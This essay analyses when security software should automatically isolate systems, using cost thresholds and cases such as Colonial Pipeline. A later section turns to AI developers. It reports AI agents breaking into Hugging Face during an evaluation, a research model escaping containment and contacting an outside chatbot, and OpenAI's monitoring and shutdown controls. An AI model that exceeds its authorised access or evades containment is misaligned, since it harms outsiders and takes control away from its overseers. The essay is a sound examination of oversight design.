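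The need for approval probably explains part of the difference. Microsoft also says that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated because security teams lack the capacity. If staff also never reviewed 42% of the removals awaiting approval, they would remove 58 of every 100 samples. Full automation would remove all 100, or 72% more, even if the customers were otherwise identical. That would be a real benefit of automation, and more than enough to explain the reported gap.

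But removing more malware doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Some of the extra samples may have been old email attachments that nobody would have opened. The comparison doesn't count harmless files that Defender removed by mistake, or the outages those mistakes caused. Most of these repairs affect a file or a program, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen if the software could isolate an order server.

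### Faster attackers

The case for autonomous response gets stronger as attackers speed up. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder first gaining access and moving to another machine. According to its annual Global Threat Reports, the average for criminal groups fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

The average is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker who has reached a second machine after 29 minutes hasn't yet encrypted the whole company. In the earlier formula, the damage during the delay, l(t), may still be a small part of L, so an analyst who disconnects both machines after half an hour can prevent most of the harm. CrowdStrike also sells protection against fast attackers, and its figures cover only the intrusions it observed. At the HSE, the attacker took 50 days to get from the first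 workstation to the servers.

AI could make attackers faster and more numerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks once they have an initial foothold. AISI reports that in one round of tests in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small company network in six of ten attempts and a second test, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

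By December the models had improved considerably. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses in it, but a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

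None of these networks had active defenders, so the results can't show whether a defender who acts in 10 seconds does better than one who acts in 10 minutes. AISI notes that the models in the earlier tests also weren't penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so they could ignore the risk of detection.

The low cost of attacks could still change the calculation by making them more common. At the company whose detector flags about 10 attacks and 100 harmless sessions a day, 9% of alarms are right. If attacks grow tenfold and false alarms stay the same, about 50% will be right. That is above the 37.5% threshold for acting when a wrongful action costs $300,000, so acting on every alarm would now be better than ignoring them all, even though the detector would be no more accurate. An operator that set its limits in 2024 should check whether they are still appropriate.

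### Attackers who provoke a response

More automation can also weaken a defence. In Canale's simulation, the version with automatic containment stopped fewer attacks than human reviewers did because its language model dismissed real ones. CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted hospitals with no attacker involved. Attackers can also trigger a security tool so that it cuts off its owner's services.

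Many companies, for example, use a fixed rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords, which stops people from guessing. But anyone who knows the username can enter wrong passwords on purpose and lock the owner out. Microsoft warns in its guidance on account lockouts that attackers can use them to deny service. A learned detector might be harder to trigger deliberately because its criteria are less obvious, but attackers who can experiment may still find out what sets it off.

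Deliberate false alarms do more harm than accidental ones because the attacker can choose the target and the time. Suppose a retailer's AI wrongly isolates four machines a year by accident. Most are laptops, and the average cost is $1,000, for a yearly total of $4,000. An attacker who could provoke the same number of mistakes would aim at the order server, where each costs $60,000, for a total of $240,000. An operator who estimates D from past accidents will therefore underestimate it if attackers learn how to trigger the response.

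Even when analysts must approve each isolation, an attacker can produce so many alarms that they miss the real one or get used to dismissing that type of alarm. Requiring approval therefore changes the likely damage from an outage to a missed threat. A cap on automatic isolations, or a protected list that includes the order server, limits the outage more directly.

There seem to be few public cases of attackers provoking an AI into disconnecting something important. Intruders already inside a network often have simpler ways to disrupt it. Such attacks may become more common if more companies give AI the authority to disconnect systems, since attackers gain little by provoking software that can't act.

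### When an uptime duty favours acting

Attacks can cause outages too, so even an operator judged only on availability may have reason to act against them. In a 2025 SANS survey of industrial organisations, 40.3% of security incidents caused downtime, though some of it may have come from precautionary shutdowns rather than the attackers' actions.

The figure gives a rough idea of when acting would reduce downtime. Suppose that an incident which stops a plant does so for 24 hours on average, and that disconnecting the suspect system prevents this. A real incident then has an average cost of 0.403 × 24, or about 9.7 hours. The threshold depends on how long a needless disconnection lasts:

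| Downtime from a needless disconnection | Chance of a real incident above which acting reduces downtime |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 4 hours | 29% |
| 12 hours | 55% |

If a plant can reconnect a system in half an hour, it should disconnect that system on fairly weak evidence of an attack, even if uptime is its only concern. A plant that needs half a day to restart should wait until an attack is more likely than not. Both plants could have the same availability target, so the target alone doesn't determine how cautious an operator should be.

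Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer. According to Senate testimony by the chief executive, Joseph Blount, staff began to shut down the pipeline at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10. No AI was involved in the decision.

The ransomware was in the company's office network. Blount said Colonial stopped the pipeline to keep the ransomware from reaching the computers that controlled it, and the company found no evidence that the ransomware had reached those computers. CNN reported that Colonial was also concerned about billing customers while its office systems were down. The pipeline didn't restart until 12 May, and some petrol stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half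 of it.

It is hard to say whether the shutdown was too cautious or not cautious enough. It stopped the pipeline for about five and a half days, and would have done so whether or not the threat to Colonial's controls was real, so the relevant threshold is D/L. If infected controls would have stopped the pipeline for 30 days, that threshold is about 18%, and the shutdown reduced expected downtime if the ransomware's chance of reaching the controls was higher. Nobody had time to estimate that chance between 5 and 6 in the morning. The calculation also leaves out the risk of a spill, which would have been a good reason to stop at a lower probability.

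Colonial could probably have reduced the cost by preparing better. In 2022 the US pipeline regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million for several alleged failures, including inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart. A company that can run safely by hand while its computers are disconnected has a much lower D, so it can justify disconnecting them sooner.

Colonial and the HSE both cared about keeping services running, and both ended up shutting down nearly everything themselves. If an operator refused a small, early disconnection to avoid an outage and had to shut down its whole network as a result, its caution would have caused a larger outage than it prevented. Neither case quite proves that this happened. The HSE's early inaction may have been neglect rather than caution. Colonial's attackers got in through an old remote-access account that didn't require a second login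 step, and the company could have closed that account without interrupting service.

### Do AI developers face the same pressure?

AI companies also have to decide how readily their safeguards should interrupt something useful. A misuse filter, for example, blocks requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Blocking a chemistry student's harmless question would be a false positive.

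Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. The filter also refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. An earlier version resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

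On a service with 10 million requests a day, that improvement would reduce refusals from 38,000 to 5,000. There is clearly pressure to interrupt users less, but Anthropic responded with a better detector instead of putting the old one in monitor mode. Blocking is easier to justify here because a mistaken refusal does little harm. If each needless refusal costs $1 and only one of the 5,000 blocked requests is dangerous, the filter is worthwhile as long as that request would have caused more than about $5,000 of harm. The service also stays up for everyone else, so a refusal is more like blocking one connection than isolating a server.

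Stopping a model during training or testing is a bigger step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted afterwards. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

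OpenAI's rule reverses the usual arrangement in hospitals and company networks, where the system stays on unless someone is convinced that the threat is real. If staff can't tell either way, the rule favours a pause. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and said that the wider security work had caused great cost and delay. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

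The new rules didn't work as intended in the next incident. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The delay came from the broken mechanism, and the account gives no sign that anyone was reluctant to use it.

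OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* recounted in November that the company had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds don't include detection or the half hour that staff may take to decide, so the whole process could still take an hour. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops too, just as many industrial shutdown valves close when they lose power. An operator with a strict availability target would need a very reliable control system before accepting this design.

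OpenAI could accept it more easily because Control Room covers research, and no outside customer loses a service when a training run stops. Engineers can usually save a run and continue later, although OpenAI decided to retrain the model involved in the September incident from scratch. The main harm from a pause is delay, which matters a great deal to a company racing its competitors but doesn't breach an uptime duty.

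A developer can therefore resist a pause for reasons unrelated to availability. Shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, or it may have underestimated the risk because delay was expensive. Like the retailer with the order server, an AI company bears most of the losses from stopping, but perhaps only a small part of the harm from continuing, which also falls on outsiders.

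Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and power companies already rely on would be a closer comparison, because the developer would cause outages for customers who might have no substitute ready. OpenAI's halts in research are poor evidence of how quickly it would decide to withdraw such a model.

### Studies that would help

The most convincing test would introduce autonomous response at comparable sites in a random order. A hospital group with 40 sites, for example, could begin with human approval everywhere and let the AI isolate office computers at five more sites each month. Researchers could then compare sites that had switched with those still waiting, and each site with its own past. The random order would prevent the most capable security teams from all going first, which is the weakness of Microsoft's comparison. MADIT-RIT randomly assigned defibrillator settings even though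 a wrong setting could kill, so a trial on office computers should be acceptable.

To test whether caution about outages weakens defence, researchers would need to count downtime from attacks together with downtime from mistaken defensive actions, along with stolen data and missed threats. Otherwise a site could appear to improve when it had only replaced one kind of outage with another.

A trial of whether autonomous response prevents serious attacks would have to be large, because such attacks are rare. If 5% of sites suffer one each year and autonomous response halves that share, a simple comparison would need about 900 sites with it and 900 without it, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital group with 40 sites could only measure the results of more frequent events, such as how long containment takes and how often the AI isolates a healthy computer.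 A security vendor with thousands of customers could run the full trial.

Vendors could also learn a lot from data they already have. Incidents just above and just below the confidence level at which Defender acts automatically should be nearly alike except for the response, so a difference in how far the attackers spread would probably be due to the automatic action. Microsoft could also compare customers whose default it changed to full automation with customers whose default stayed the same, before and after the change. That would be informative if both groups had been following similar trends beforehand.

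Neither method would show how well autonomous response copes with attackers more capable than today's. To test this, AISI or a similar body could add defenders to its simulated networks and run the same attacks against three versions of the defence: one that only raises alarms, one that waits for a person's approval, and one that acts at once. The networks would need ordinary users and harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as nightly backups, so that the defence could make mistakes. The attacker should also be free to provoke false alarms. If the networks lost less service in total with the version that acts at once, there would be a good case for giving it more authority on similar real networks.

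To find out whether operators are too cautious, researchers would also have to ask them to estimate D, L and the share of alarms that are right, then compare the resulting thresholds with the settings on their machines. If a laptop's threshold was 5% and half of the alarms had been right for years, requiring approval to isolate it would be hard to defend unless the reviewers were fast and accurate. Researchers might also find operators who let software isolate servers on evidence far too weak to justify it.
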